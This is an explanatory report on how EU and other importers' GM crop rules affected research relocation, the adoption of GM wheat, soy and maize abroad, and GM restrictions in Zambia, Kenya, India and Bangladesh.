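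The published results also do not show how many of the cancelled projects restarted in another country. According to the press release, large companies had moved research and trials out of the EU, while small ones had stopped. Lheureux and Menrad, who had both worked on the Commission study, were more cautious and wrote that they expected this to happen if the slowdown continued.

Their expectation makes sense, because multinationals with laboratories and customers on several continents can transfer projects between them. Small breeders usually cannot, and public institutes depend on national funding. According to a US Department of Agriculture report quoted by Ricroch and colleagues, the media debate in Italy made biotech research so unpopular with politicians that public and private funding had "gradually been cut to zero".

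The trial records are consistent with this. Research institutes submitted around half of the EU's trial notifications just after the new directive took effect in 2002, but only 15 percent in 2007, when large companies submitted almost 80 percent. The total roughly doubled, but the number from institutes still fell, from perhaps 30 a year to 17. The Commission's 2008 study suggests several possible reasons, including the cost of complying with the rules, changing research interests, and vandalism by activists, who had destroyed many trials. Small organisations found it harder to absorb these losses.

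When these smaller organisations stopped, Europe lost a different kind of research from that done by large companies. Between 1991 and 2001, large companies ran nearly three quarters of their trials on maize, oilseed rape and sugar beet, mostly modified to resist weedkillers, pests or disease. Universities and institutes worked more on fruit, trees and vegetables. They also aimed to change the quality of the crop in 31 percent of their trials, compared with 23 percent for private companies.

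The range of crops narrowed as well. Maize rose from 26 percent of EU notifications in 1991–2001 to 57 percent in 2001–2007, while oilseed rape fell from 21 to 3 percent and sugar beet from 16 to 1 percent. Companies may have shifted towards the crop most likely to be approved, or they may have finished testing some of their other crops.

### Companies that left

BASF is the standard example of relocation. In January 2012 it announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and close two smaller sites in Germany and Sweden. In the press release, which GMWatch reproduced in *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), BASF blamed a "lack of acceptance" among consumers, farmers and politicians rather than singling out the law.

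BASF's job figures show that only part of this work crossed the Atlantic. The company planned to transfer 123 positions to other sites and abolish 78, and expected to have 140 fewer positions in Europe overall. If the 140 includes the 78, only about 60 positions would leave Europe and a similar number would move within it. BASF strengthened its research laboratories in Ghent and Berlin because of the universities and institutes there.

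BASF also ended work it had no reason to move. It stopped developing products meant only for European fields, including Amflora and other starch potatoes, a potato resistant to late blight and a wheat resistant to fungal disease. A year later, it dropped its remaining EU applications for potatoes (BASF, 2013).

BASF had employed plant scientists in North Carolina since 1998, and it announced a $33 million expansion there the month after the move (BASF, 2012). Four years later, it planned to cut about 350 of its 700 plant biotechnology research jobs, including 140 in North America and 180 in Europe (BASF, 2016). It wanted to drop projects that were technically very difficult, slow and expensive. European rules therefore cannot explain all of the company's retreat from plant biotechnology.

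Other accounts make the loss sound larger. Gleim and Smyth, who held an industry research chair at the University of Saskatchewan, wrote in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that BASF's move meant the loss of "several hundred jobs". They also quoted a Bayer employee's claim that the EU's share of world spending on agricultural research fell from a third to less than a tenth in 20 years. Even if this is correct, a falling share does not show that money moved. If European spending had stayed constant while spending elsewhere grew to four and a half times its original level, Europe's share would have dropped from a third to a tenth even if no projects had left.

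Companies again spoke of leaving after the EU's top court ruled in July 2018 that gene-edited plants fall under the GM rules. European Biotechnology's *CJEU ruling triggers exodus of EU plant research* reported that the German sugar beet breeder KWS said it would focus on developing gene-edited crops for markets outside the EU, and that the Dutch seed potato company HZPC said it would move its CRISPR research abroad. The vegetable breeder Rijk Zwaan chose to stay and keep using CRISPR for research, but not for developing varieties. A Belgian spin-out working on disease-resistant bananas lost €1 million in venture capital and a commercial partner.

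*Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques* (Jorasch, 2020) reports a survey of 62 plant-breeding companies. About 40 percent of small and medium-sized companies and 33 percent of large ones had stopped or reduced gene-editing work since the ruling. All the large companies, but only about 20 percent of the others, had shifted product development towards markets outside the EU. About half of the smaller companies continued some work at the same level, since they could use gene editing to study what genes do without creating a plant for sale.

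The survey has some weaknesses. Only 10 percent of the companies were large, so "all the large companies" means about six. Euroseeds, the industry association that ran the survey and employed Jorasch, was collecting evidence for the Commission's review of the law, so its members had an incentive to stress the damage. Companies can also develop a crop for a foreign market without moving the laboratory, since a scientist in Germany can edit a soybean for Brazil.

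Still, the contrast between large and small companies matches what Lheureux and Menrad predicted 16 years earlier. Strict rules seem to push multinationals towards foreign customers and push some smaller companies out of the work.

### GM farming abroad

World GM crop area almost tripled during the moratorium, from 27.8 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, and reached 216 million in 2025. The EU's roughly 74,000 hectares are about 0.03 percent of the 2025 total. Its share was already only 0.06 percent in 2018, when farmers in Spain and Portugal planted 120,990 hectares.

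The world figures come from organisations close to the industry and do not always match official ones. AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) reports that Europe's GM area grew by 37.2 percent, or 179,000 hectares, in one year. That implies a total of about 660,000 hectares, roughly nine times the official EU figure. AgbioInvestor's "Europe" presumably includes countries outside the EU, and its count includes land planted with seed that farmers saved from earlier harvests. This difference barely affects the world total, but it would badly distort a comparison of European countries.

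Growth abroad counts as relocation only if the EU's halt caused it, in which case growth should have accelerated while the halt lasted. The table uses yearly figures from *Biotech Crop Highlights in 2018*, published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops.

| Period | EU approvals | World GM area at start and end (million hectares) | Average growth per year (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
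| 1996–1998 | Open until late 1998 | 1.7 to 27.8 | 13.1 |
| 1998–2004 | Halted until May 2004 | 27.8 to 81.0 | 8.9 |
| 2004–2010 | Resumed, mostly for imports | 81.0 to 148.0 | 11.2 |
| 2010–2018 | Mostly for imports | 148.0 to 191.7 | 5.5 |

Growth was slower during the halt than before or just after it. This does not support the idea that the halt pushed planting abroad, but it also does not prove that the EU had no influence, because many other things affected the pace.

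It is also hard to see how the halt could have moved GM farming abroad. European farmers who could not plant GM maize could still plant conventional maize on the same land, so Argentina did not need to grow more GM maize to replace a lost European harvest. The best candidate for relocation is the GM soybean area that Romania gave up when it joined the EU. Even if South American farmers replaced every hectare, this would have been about 0.1 percent of the world's GM area at the time.

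Recent growth in GM planting has other causes. According to AgbioInvestor figures in AgriBusiness Global, China's GM area rose by 79 percent in 2025 as the country continued to introduce GM maize and soybeans, and Brazil's reached 70 million hectares. European rules may even have slowed planting in some countries, because exporters had to consider whether Europe would accept their crops.

The American lead in developing GM crops also began before the halt. *Normative Criteria and Their Inclusion in a Regulatory Framework*, a paper on gene-editing policy, attributes it to much higher US public spending on life sciences and to differences between American and European industry. When governments tightened pesticide rules from the 1970s, European companies tried to make cleaner pesticides, while American biotechnology companies worked on new plants. American companies therefore dominated the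 market from the beginning, and their European competitors may have stood to gain from slowing GM crops down.

By contrast, a 2015 US Department of Agriculture report on the EU, summarised in AgroPages' *Biotechnology and other new production technologies in EU* (2015), describes Europe as a leader in plant biotechnology research until the 1990s. Both accounts could be right if Europe was strong in research but weak in bringing products to market. The report also notes that several private developers had recently moved experiments to countries such as the United States, where activists were less likely to destroy them. A more permissive law would not have stopped activists from destroying experiments in Europe.

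### Imported feed

The EU never stopped consuming GM crops. The same American report estimated that the EU imported about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy products a year, worth around $15 billion, and that about 90 percent was GM. The EU also bought 6 million tonnes of maize products, about a quarter of them GM. Most of these imports fed pigs, poultry and cattle.

Imports have not declined much since. In the year to June 2025, the EU imported 20.1 million tonnes of soybean meal, the protein-rich material left after processors press out the oil, and 14.5 million tonnes of whole beans, according to the trade news service eFeedLink (2025). Soybean meal consumption that season was the highest since 2008/09, partly because soy was cheap and rapeseed and sunflower harvests were poor (eFeedLink 2026, citing another US government report). The German oilseed association UFOP (2026) counted 8.7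 million tonnes of whole-bean imports between July 2025 and mid-March 2026, about 1.1 million fewer than in the same period a year earlier. Williams' *EU soybean imports seen at 13.7M tons in 2026/27* reports the US forecast of 13.7 million tonnes for the 2026/27 season.

The 90 percent estimate is more than a decade old but probably still about right. The United States and Brazil supply most of the EU's soybeans, and by Allmark's figures nearly all of the crop in both countries is GM. The GM share of European imports should be somewhat lower, because some buyers pay extra for non-GM soy.

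Growing the whole GM soybeans that the EU bought in 2024/25 would take over 4 million hectares at a yield of three tonnes per hectare, nearly 60 times the area of GM crops in the EU. The soybean meal it bought would add millions of hectares more. The EU's rules therefore limited the growing of GM crops in Europe far more than their use in European farming.

But Europe already depended on American soybeans when the first GM varieties arrived in 1996, so these imports did not replace a European crop that the moratorium had suppressed. EU farmers grow only about 1.1 million hectares of soybeans, with an expected harvest of 3 million tonnes in 2026/27. GM seed might have made the crop more attractive to them, as it did in Romania, but the EU would have needed several times as much soybean land to replace imports. Most of the GM soy in European feed would probably have come from the Americas under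 any European law.

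## Did European rules hold back crops in countries that sell to Europe?

European rules helped keep GM wheat out of North American fields but did much less to slow GM soybeans and maize. The difference depends on who eats the crop and how much exporters would lose if a foreign buyer refused it. Other large buyers, such as China and Brazil, can hold back a crop in the same way.

### How a buyer can block a crop abroad

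An importing country has no authority over what foreign farmers plant, but it can influence their choices through the grain trade:

1. A seed company wins approval for a GM crop in an exporting country before a major importing country has approved it. Traders call this asynchronous approval.
2. Some farmers plant the crop. Pollen, shared machinery, lorries and silos carry traces of it into ordinary grain.
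3. Inspectors in the importing country find the traces and reject the cargo.
4. Buyers there turn to other suppliers because the next cargo might also fail, so farmers who never planted the crop lose sales too.
5. Farm groups and grain traders foresee all this and oppose the crop at home, even if their own regulators consider it safe.

The EU's 0.9 percent labelling threshold applies only to approved GM crops. The EU has zero tolerance for unapproved ones, as Ontario Grain Farmer's *The problem with GM wheat is not the science* explains. In 2011 the Commission relaxed this slightly for animal feed, which can now contain up to 0.1 percent of certain GM crops that are awaiting EU approval or whose approval has expired.

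In 2009, tests on a Canadian flax shipment bound for Europe found small amounts of Triffid, an unauthorised GM flax. The EU, which had been buying 68 percent of Canada's flax exports, effectively closed its market, which cost the industry an estimated $29.1 million. Canadian exporters then tested every flax shipment to Europe until May 2026.

Keeping GM grain completely separate is difficult. In 2018 Canadian inspectors identified a few GM wheat plants beside a road in Alberta as a Monsanto line from field trials around 2000. The nearest trial site was about 300 kilometres away, and nobody could explain how the plants got there, according to *Wheat*, a web page by the Canadian Biotechnology Action Network, which campaigns against GM crops.

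Exporters can keep small quantities of non-GM crops separate if a customer pays for it. Infocampo's *Rumbo a Dinamarca* (2026) reports that the Argentine province of Entre Ríos sent its first shipment of non-GM soybean meal, 12,000 tonnes, to Denmark in July 2026. Argentina exports 27 million tonnes of soybean meal a year, according to the US Department of Agriculture's annual report on Argentine biotechnology (Yankelevich 2025), so the shipment was less than 0.05 percent of annual exports.

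### Why farmers might oppose a crop that raises their yields

Some simple arithmetic shows why farmers might not want a better seed on the market. Suppose they plant a GM crop on a share *a* of the land, where it raises yields by a fraction *g*. A buyer who normally takes a share *m* of the harvest then refuses all of the country's grain, and farmers have to sell that part elsewhere at a discount *d*. As a group they lose money if

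*md* > *ag*

For Argentine wheat, it is realistic to assume that one buyer has 45 percent of the market and that a new seed yields 8 percent more. If farmers plant the seed on a tenth of the land, they gain 0.8 percent as a group. A discount of only 1.8 percent on the grain the buyer refuses would cancel this gain, even before counting the extra price of the seed.

If the discount were 5 percent, every farmer would lose about 2.3 percent of income, but those who planted the seed would also gain 8 percent. Each farmer would therefore have a reason to plant it, although farmers as a group would be worse off. This helps explain why farm organisations tried to keep GM wheat off the market instead of leaving the choice to their members.

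The formula also suggests that a buyer can deter a new crop more easily than an established one. Traces of the crop can close a market, so the loss hardly depends on how much of it farmers grow, while the gain grows with the area planted. With the same 5 percent discount, farmers as a group gain more than they lose once the crop covers more than about 28 percent of the land.

### Roundup Ready wheat

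In 1997, Monsanto began developing a wheat that tolerates its weedkiller Roundup. It sought approval in the United States and Canada, where growers feared the wheat would drive away their European and Japanese customers. Europe and Japan had bought around 45 percent of US wheat exports over the previous decade, according to an EU news report in Times Higher Education, *The beginning of the end for genetically engineered crop technology?* (2004). That figure looks too high for all US wheat exports and may refer only to spring wheat, the type Monsanto was modifying.

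On 10 May 2004 Monsanto put its GM wheat project on hold. The company said the wheat was less attractive commercially than its other crops, Just Food reported. Monsanto had invested less than $5 million in wheat that financial year, and it expected other GM wheat traits to be ready in four to eight years. In June it withdrew its applications in every country, except for a nearly complete food-safety review in the United States.

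No regulator had rejected the wheat. *End of line for Roundup Ready wheat* (The Western Producer, 2004) quotes a company spokesperson as saying "this was not a food and feed safety issue". The Canadian Wheat Board, which marketed western Canada's wheat, had fought the product but did not oppose GM wheat in principle. It wanted the industry to set up a system for segregating GM grain first.

Monsanto's commercial explanation is compatible with the farmers' fears, because wheat that foreign millers refuse is a poor investment. It is harder to say how much of the refusal was due to European law. Monsanto withdrew its applications a month after the EU approved Bt11 sweetcorn and ended its moratorium, so the return of EU approvals did not prevent the withdrawal. Japan mattered as well. EU approval also would not have obliged European millers to buy the wheat, and food companies did not stock the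 sweetcorn even after it was approved.

Opposition to GM wheat continued. CBAN cites a 2009 Canadian Wheat Board survey in which 69 percent of farmers opposed introducing it "at this time". In Australia, a 2012 industry report concluded that buyers of more than 80 percent of the country's wheat exports by value would not accept GM wheat. Monsanto restarted its GM wheat research in 2009 and partnered with BASF in 2010, but farmers still cannot buy GM wheat from either company.

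### HB4 wheat

The first GM wheat to reach farmers came from Bioceres, a much smaller Argentine company, which developed it with the French breeder Florimond Desprez. The wheat, called HB4, has a sunflower gene intended to help it withstand drought and a bacterial gene that makes it tolerate the weedkiller glufosinate.

The Argentine government hesitated for years to approve HB4 because of concerns about its export markets. Santiago del Solar, chief of staff to the agriculture minister from 2017 to 2019, told Ontario Grain Farmer that he had resisted pressure from seed companies and soybean processors to approve it. He said that whether HB4 worked was a question for researchers, and that his concern was the market.

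In October 2020 a new government approved the wheat on condition that Brazil accept it. Brazil had bought 45 percent of Argentina's wheat exports the year before, according to Farm Policy News' *Argentina- First Country to Approve GMO Wheat and Expects Authorization from Brazil* (2020). Sixteen organisations from the Argentine grain trade objected. They accepted that the technology posed no environmental or health risks but warned of "commercial risks" to exports.

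Brazil allowed imports of HB4 flour in November 2021 and cultivation in 2023. Paraguay also approved cultivation in 2023, and in August 2024 the United States became the fourth country to do so (Jenkins, 2024, *USDA Gives GM Wheat the Green Light*). Bioceres began selling the seed in Argentina, the first commercial sale of GM wheat anywhere.

But Argentine farmers have planted HB4 wheat on only about 50,000 hectares since its approval, less than 1 percent of the 6.5 million hectares of wheat they were due to harvest in the 2025/26 season. CBAN says most of that planting was to produce more seed.

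American farmers are still waiting for a commercial launch. Wheat growers' and exporters' associations welcomed the 2024 decision but called it only the first step towards sale, according to Agri-Pulse's *Drought resistant wheat clears key regulatory hurdle*. Bioceres and its partner in Colorado have promised to follow the industry's principles for introducing GM wheat. The exporters' association was "listening closely" to farmers and global customers, its president said in Western Ag Network's *Bioceres Crop Solutions and Colorado Wheat Research Foundation Partner*.

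Bioceres is in financial trouble. In March 2026 an Argentine judge ordered bankruptcy proceedings against Bioceres SA, the parent of Bioceres Crop Solutions, which markets HB4. The subsidiary's shares were trading at about $0.24 in October, down from a peak of $16 (Bertello, *Millones en juego*, 2026). According to La Nación's *Señales alentadoras* (2026), it had just reported an operating profit of $0.6 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, after cutting costs and improving its crop nutrition business. Because the subsidiary sells crop nutrition products as well as HB4, its finances are weak evidence about the wheat.

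### Other reasons why GM wheat failed

HB4 might have sold poorly even if every country had approved it. Independent trials found a smaller benefit than Bioceres advertised. Fernanda González, a wheat physiologist at Argentina's public agricultural research institute, compared yields in 29 field environments and found an average advantage of 8 percent, and about 13 percent in drought-prone places. The advantage mostly disappeared where water was plentiful. In 2020 Bioceres had claimed nearly 20 percent in average conditions and at least 40 percent in extreme drought. CBAN still says that no independent data support HB4, but González's trials contradict this.

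Farmers choose a whole variety, not just one gene. Matías Kugler, an Argentine farmer and early investor in Bioceres, found that HB4 raised yields under stress but that the varieties carrying it could not compete with the best conventional wheat. Bioceres is trying to fix this by working with a larger seed company. American officials likewise reported in 2024 that people in the Canadian industry blamed the country's lack of GM wheat on low yields in trials as well as on foreign markets.

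Seed companies also find it harder to make money from wheat when farmers can save part of their harvest and replant it, as Argentine law allows. Farmers normally buy hybrid seed every year because saved seed performs worse. La Nación's *Bayer acelera una apuesta por el trigo híbrido* (2026) reports that Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, licensed hybrid wheat from the French breeder RAGT in July 2026 and forecast sales of up to €1 billion a year by the mid-2040s. Seed saving may therefore have helped make wheat unattractive to Monsanto in 2004. But it cannot explain why farmers and grain traders campaigned against the product, and Argentine farmers are also allowed to replant soybeans, yet nearly all of those are GM.

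Buyers have continued to refuse HB4 wheat even after approvals abroad removed the risk that inspectors would reject a cargo. Brazil has approved HB4, and CBAN counts 12 countries that allow people to eat it. Yet del Solar said that when he delivers wheat to the trading company Cargill, he has to guarantee that it contains no GM grain.

### Why soybeans and maize spread anyway

In Argentina, 100 percent of soybeans and 99 percent of maize are GM, according to Yankelevich. Unlike wheat, both crops are used mostly for animal feed or biofuel, as Buenos Aires Times' *Bioceres’ GMO wheat is safe for production, US says* reports. The EU requires a GM label on the feed but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that eat it, so shoppers have no GM label to avoid.

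Timing helped soybeans too. The EU approved Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean for import in 1996, so exporters were already legally selling GM soybeans to Europe when governments there stopped approving new GM crops two years later.

Maize is a better test, because American farmers planted GM varieties that the EU had not approved and lost most of their European sales. The area of Bt maize still kept growing. They sell most of their maize at home, so Europe was too small a market to make them give up the seed. If they had exported most of it to Europe, they might have behaved more like wheat growers.

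Europe's dependence on imported feed also limits what it can refuse. In April 2026 European importers issued at least three alerts about traces of HB4 in Argentine soybean meal arriving in the Netherlands. Bioceres has put the HB4 trait into soybeans as well as wheat, and the EU has approved neither. Farmers grow HB4 soybeans on only 2,500 of Argentina's 16.5 million soybean hectares, under a company scheme meant to keep them separate from other soybeans. The head of Argentina's chamber of grain processors and exporters argued that the test had detected a different GM trait, but the Dutch food safety authority said it had sequenced HB4 specifically.

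Argentine exporters suffered little damage in the first days after the detection reports. Their soybean meal lost value relative to Chicago futures, the world benchmark, but those futures rose by nearly 3 percent, so the export price still went up, according to S&P Global's *EU GMO detection reports pressure Argentine meal basis, fuel CBOT's rally* (2026). Argentina and Brazil had supplied 85.4 percent of the EU's imported soybean meal since the previous July, and one American trader expected the EU to "fix its regulations" before switching much of its demand to the United States. European buyers could do without Canadian flax, so its growers had no such protection.

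### China and other buyers

A buyer can disrupt a crop's export market even without a campaign against GM food, as China did with MIR162, an insect-resistant maize. The Swiss company Syngenta began selling it to American farmers for planting in 2011. The EU approved it for import in 2012, but China was still reviewing it in November 2013, when Chinese inspectors began rejecting American cargoes that contained it. They continued until China approved the maize in December 2014.

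American farmers and grain companies sued Syngenta for selling the seed too early, and it eventually agreed to pay $1.51 billion to settle. A record American harvest in 2013 had also pushed down the price of maize, so the rejections were only part of the reason the plaintiffs had earned less. But the lawsuits gave seed companies a strong reason to wait for China's approval before launching their next products.

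Argentina has made this kind of waiting official policy. Its government assesses the safety of each new GM variety and checks whether the crop's main buyers have approved it. If an important buyer has not, officials can make their approval conditional. Yankelevich names China as the main market for soybeans and Brazil as the main market for wheat and maize. In June 2026 officials approved a new insect-resistant maize after less than six months of review, including the review of its effect on exports, according to 3tres3's *Argentina is the first country to approve a new corn technology* (2026).

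European approvals still matter under this policy. On 27 November, Infocampo's *Biotecnología* (2026) reported that Argentina had approved a soybean that resists insects and tolerates two weedkillers, but that companies may sell it only once the EU approves it too. Argentina takes about eight months to approve a GM crop, whereas Corteva's maize took more than three years in the EU. If a company applied to both at once and the EU took as long as it did for that maize, Argentine farmers would get the seed about two and a half years after their own regulators approved it.

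### Did Europe deter crops designed for consumers?

Europe may also have discouraged companies from developing some crops. Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett investigated this in a 2009 Nature Biotechnology paper on product-quality innovations. These change the harvested product, for example by improving its nutrition, slowing its ripening or making it easier to process, whereas herbicide tolerance and insect resistance mainly help the farmer.

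The researchers traced the history of 558 product-quality innovations and surveyed 49 more that they expected developers to complete by 2015. Scientists had made many breakthroughs in fruit ripening and flower colour in the 1980s, and the researchers would have expected more activity as products reached the market, but innovation levelled off around 1998 and then declined. In UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, Zilberman linked the drop most closely to the European moratorium and its effects on regulators in other countries.

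The cost of development makes this plausible. In work published in 2009 and 2010, researchers estimated that bringing one GM trait to market cost $50–100 million, about 70 percent of it for late development and regulatory filings. A company that earned $10 per hectare would need to sell enough seed for 5 to 10 million hectares to recover that. It could reach that area in one year on Argentina's soybean fields alone, but probably never with a GM lettuce. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* (2021) similarly argues that high costs and unpredictable decisions limited developers to crops and traits with a high return.

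But the study followed a single worldwide trend, with nothing to compare it against. The timing also raises doubts, because innovation levelled off in about the year the moratorium began, and research projects take years to plan and complete. British supermarkets were already dropping GM ingredients in 1998, so a loss of customers could explain the decline just as well as a change in the law. The conclusion also suited the members of the Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body that paid for part of the research.

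Some early products failed for other reasons. The Flavr Savr tomato, which the American company Calgene had engineered to stay firm while it ripened, went on sale in the United States in 1994. It was expensive to produce and ship, and it disappeared from shops within a few years. Monsanto, which concentrated on field crops, bought Calgene in 1997. Mergers like this may have ended consumer projects that a smaller company would have continued, though high regulatory costs may have encouraged companies to merge.

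Argentina offers a partial test of the cost explanation, because since 2015 it has exempted gene-edited plants from its GM rules if they contain no foreign DNA. By 2025 its regulators had considered 161 plant cases, including plants with high oil content, less browning and altered starch. This suggests that developers become more interested in quality traits when approval is cheap. *Querían lograr un trigo con alto contenido de fibra* (Origlia, 2026) reported that a Chilean and an Argentine company had raised $2.75 million for the last stage of developing a high-fibre wheat, a small fraction of the usual cost of a GM trait.

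However, Yankelevich reports that no gene-edited product had reached the Argentine market by the end of 2025. Ten years of light regulation at home had not been enough to get one on sale. Exporters may still have worried about EU rules, though, because the EU will treat all gene-edited plants as GM until July 2028.

### Which crops were delayed, and for how long?

Roundup Ready wheat is the best candidate for a crop delayed worldwide partly because of Europe. Farmers still can't buy it in any country, more than 22 years after Monsanto gave up on it. The table lists each crop that foreign buyers could have held back, how long it was delayed, and Europe's likely part in the delay.

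| Crop | Delay by December 2026 | Europe's part |
|---|---|---|
| Roundup Ready wheat | Over 22 years, and still not on sale | Probably large, but shared with Japan and with consumer demand |
| HB4 wheat in Argentina | 13 months between Argentina's approval and Brazil's acceptance of the flour | Small, because Brazil was the main customer |
| HB4 wheat in the United States | Over two years since clearance, and still not on sale | Unclear, because the variety also needs further breeding |
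| Roundup Ready soybeans | None | None, because the EU approved imports in 1996 |
| MIR162 maize | None for American growers, but 13 months of rejected cargoes in China | None |
| Argentina's newest GM soybean | Just begun, and perhaps two to three years in all | Decisive, because sales depend on EU approval |
| Product-quality traits | Possibly decades, but no reliable estimate | Plausible but unproven |

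Some of these delays hurt farmers more than others. A soybean that arrives two years late usually replaces an older GM variety, so farmers lose only the improvement between the two. Wheat growers have had no older GM variety to use in the meantime. But Roundup Ready wheat would mainly have made weeds easier to control, and HB4 helps mostly in dry years, so the lost harvest is probably much smaller than one might expect from a 22-year delay.

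## Why did countries in Africa and Asia restrict GM crops, and have those restrictions lasted?

African and Asian governments restricted GM crops partly under European influence and partly for reasons of their own. Fear of losing European buyers cannot explain every restriction, because these governments also held back crops that their farmers would never have exported to Europe. China has since ended its restrictions on GM maize and soybeans. In Kenya and the Philippines, courts have kept some GM foods out even though the governments want them.

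Caution did not spread to all developing countries. According to ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026), 26 of them had 57 percent of the world's GM crop area in 2024. But the four largest growers, all in the Americas, have about 85 percent of the world total, so Africa and Asia can have at most 15 percent, and much of their GM area is cotton.

### Did Europe export its caution?

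The American political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European influence led African governments to restrict GM crops. South Africa was then the only African country with a large area of GM crops. Paarlberg thought that other African governments had copied the rules of rich countries whose farmers had much less need of higher yields. He said Europe had this influence because African exporters sold far more farm produce there than to the United States, European governments were large aid donors and paid for advice on drafting laws, and European campaign groups worked with local partners.

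Trade with Europe probably encouraged GM restrictions more through fear of losing exports than through actual losses. Much of what Africa sells to Europe, such as coffee, cocoa and tea, has no commercial GM version, so European inspectors would have had little to reject.

The main legal route was the Cartagena Protocol. It requires an exporter to obtain the importing country's consent before first shipping living GM seed there for planting, and the importing country must base its decision on a risk assessment. Making that decision requires an authority and a procedure, which most poor countries lacked in 2000. A United Nations programme then helped more than 100 countries design them.

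Many African governments concluded that they could not approve any GM crop until they had a biosafety law. In *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017), Wesseler, Smart and colleagues point out that Article 11 of the Protocol makes exceptions for countries without such a law. Citing Paarlberg, they add that opponents often used the drafting of a law to delay the crops. In 2000 Uganda's agricultural research organisation applied to test Bt cotton and Bt maize. The national science council refused, partly because Uganda had no biosafety policy. Parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017 and a revised one in 2018, but President Yoweri Museveni signed neither. Like the EU in 1999, Uganda kept GM crops out of commercial farming without passing a ban.

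But the Protocol does not by itself make a country restrict GM crops. Philippine regulators also base their rules on it, and their standard reviews take 35 to 40 working days, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Kenya passed a biosafety law in 2009 and then banned GM crops through a separate Cabinet decision. When the Cabinet lifted the ban ten years later, it cited the Protocol to support its decision.

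African governments also had their own concerns about GM crops. In the negotiations over the Protocol, the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher led a group of developing countries that wanted stricter terms than the EU did. They worried about who would own the seed and who would pay for any damage, concerns that had little to do with European food scares. This is evidence against the idea that Africa simply imported European caution, though Paarlberg could still be right about governments that relied on donors to write their laws. Ethiopia later relaxed its law and approved Bt cotton in 2018.

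Some foreign influence also favoured GM crops, since American aid paid for much of the work on them in poor countries. Local campaigners remain active even though they have no European ban to defend. In August 2026, Malaysian farmers, consumer associations and environmental groups urged their government to reject a field trial of GM rice, according to ABC News' *Malaysian farmers, environmental groups call for rejection of GMO rice trial* (2026).

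### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002 nearly three million Zambians needed food aid after a failed harvest. The United States offered maize, some of it GM, and President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, calling it "poison". His government then sent scientists to South Africa, the United States and Europe, and the scientists advised him to keep refusing it.

Zambian officials worried that farmers would plant some of the GM maize kernels and that the country would lose its European customers because of the resulting crops. Several neighbouring countries avoided this problem by accepting GM maize milled into flour, but Zambia refused the flour too. Its other main concern was health. Zambians eat maize at most meals, so officials doubted that the American safety record applied to them.

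Zambian farmers still do not grow GM crops commercially. Zambia is now one of the world's largest producers of white maize, the kind many Africans eat, and it exports non-GM maize. Its best reason to stay GM-free may now be to keep its customers in Africa.

### Kenya's ban and the courts

On 8 November 2012, Kenya's Cabinet banned GM food imports and the open cultivation of GM crops until scientists had reviewed the health risks. Kenyan officials cited a study published two months earlier, in which a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. The health concern came from this European study, not from European regulators. The European Food Safety Authority rejected the study, and the journal retracted it in 2013. A Kenyan task force finished its review in 2014, but the government never published it.

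Kenya Law's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025) records what happened when the government changed its mind:

1. On 3 October 2022, during a drought, the Cabinet lifted the ban.
2. On 15 December 2022 the High Court extended an order suspending that decision, citing the precautionary principle.
3. On 12 October 2023 a separate environment court ruled on another challenge and found that Kenya had adequate laws to regulate GM crops.
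4. On 7 November 2024 the High Court struck out the remaining challenges because the environment court had already decided the matter. This ended the suspension.
5. On 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal stopped the government from taking further steps to allow GM imports until it had heard an appeal.

The appeal concerned a procedural point, whether the High Court could treat the two sets of cases as the same after another of its judges had ruled that they differed. The appeal judges did not find that GM food was dangerous, but they thought GM crops would be very hard to withdraw once farmers had adopted them, so they preferred to wait. They expected the wait to last "a couple of months".

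Eighteen months later Kenya was still refusing GM maize during another drought, Sihlobo (2026) complained in *Kenya should remove restrictions on GMO maize imports from SA*. Kenya may have to import about two million tonnes of maize in 2026/27, half of what it needs, according to allAfrica's *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026). South Africa could export more than three million tonnes, but most of its crop is GM. Sihlobo speaks for the sellers, as chief economist of a South African agribusiness association.

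Kenyan opponents of GM crops have reasons unrelated to food safety. Leny (2026) reports in *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* that they fear dependence on foreign seed companies and blame low yields on poor soils and a lack of fertiliser. Some politicians also accuse the government of allowing imports that push down the price of local maize, and a general election is due in 2027. An import ban protects Kenyan growers from South African competition.

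The restriction has not covered every crop. Kenyan farmers grow GM cotton in 30 counties, and officials plan trials of GM maize and potatoes, according to The Star's *No GMO will enter Kenya without approval, Government assures* (2026).

Neighbouring Tanzania has a simpler restriction, because its government opposes GM technology. It ordered an end to field trials in 2018 and reaffirmed its position after the Kenyan ruling, according to the Daily News article *GMO rift widens*.

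### Bt brinjal in India and Bangladesh

India and Bangladesh made opposite decisions about the same insect-resistant brinjal (aubergine). India's regulator approved it in October 2009, but the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, halted it in February 2010 after holding public hearings in seven cities. He cited public opposition, objections from state governments and a lack of scientific consensus. Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024) attributes the halt to serious health concerns that emerged in field trials. This is misleading, since the regulator had reviewed the trials before approving the crop.

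Bangladesh approved four varieties of genetically modified eggplant in October 2013. A Bangladeshi public institute had bred them with American support, using the same gene as the Indian seed company Mahyco. Twenty farmers planted them in 2014, and more than 27,000 did in 2018. In a randomised trial, Akhter Ahmed and colleagues found that the crop raised yields by 51 percent and cut spending on pesticides by 37.5 percent.

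This comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of a government's decision, because farmers on both sides of the border face the same pest and people eat the vegetable in similar ways. Many Indian farmers would probably have planted Bt brinjal if allowed, and in 2019 officials found some growing illegally in the state of Haryana.

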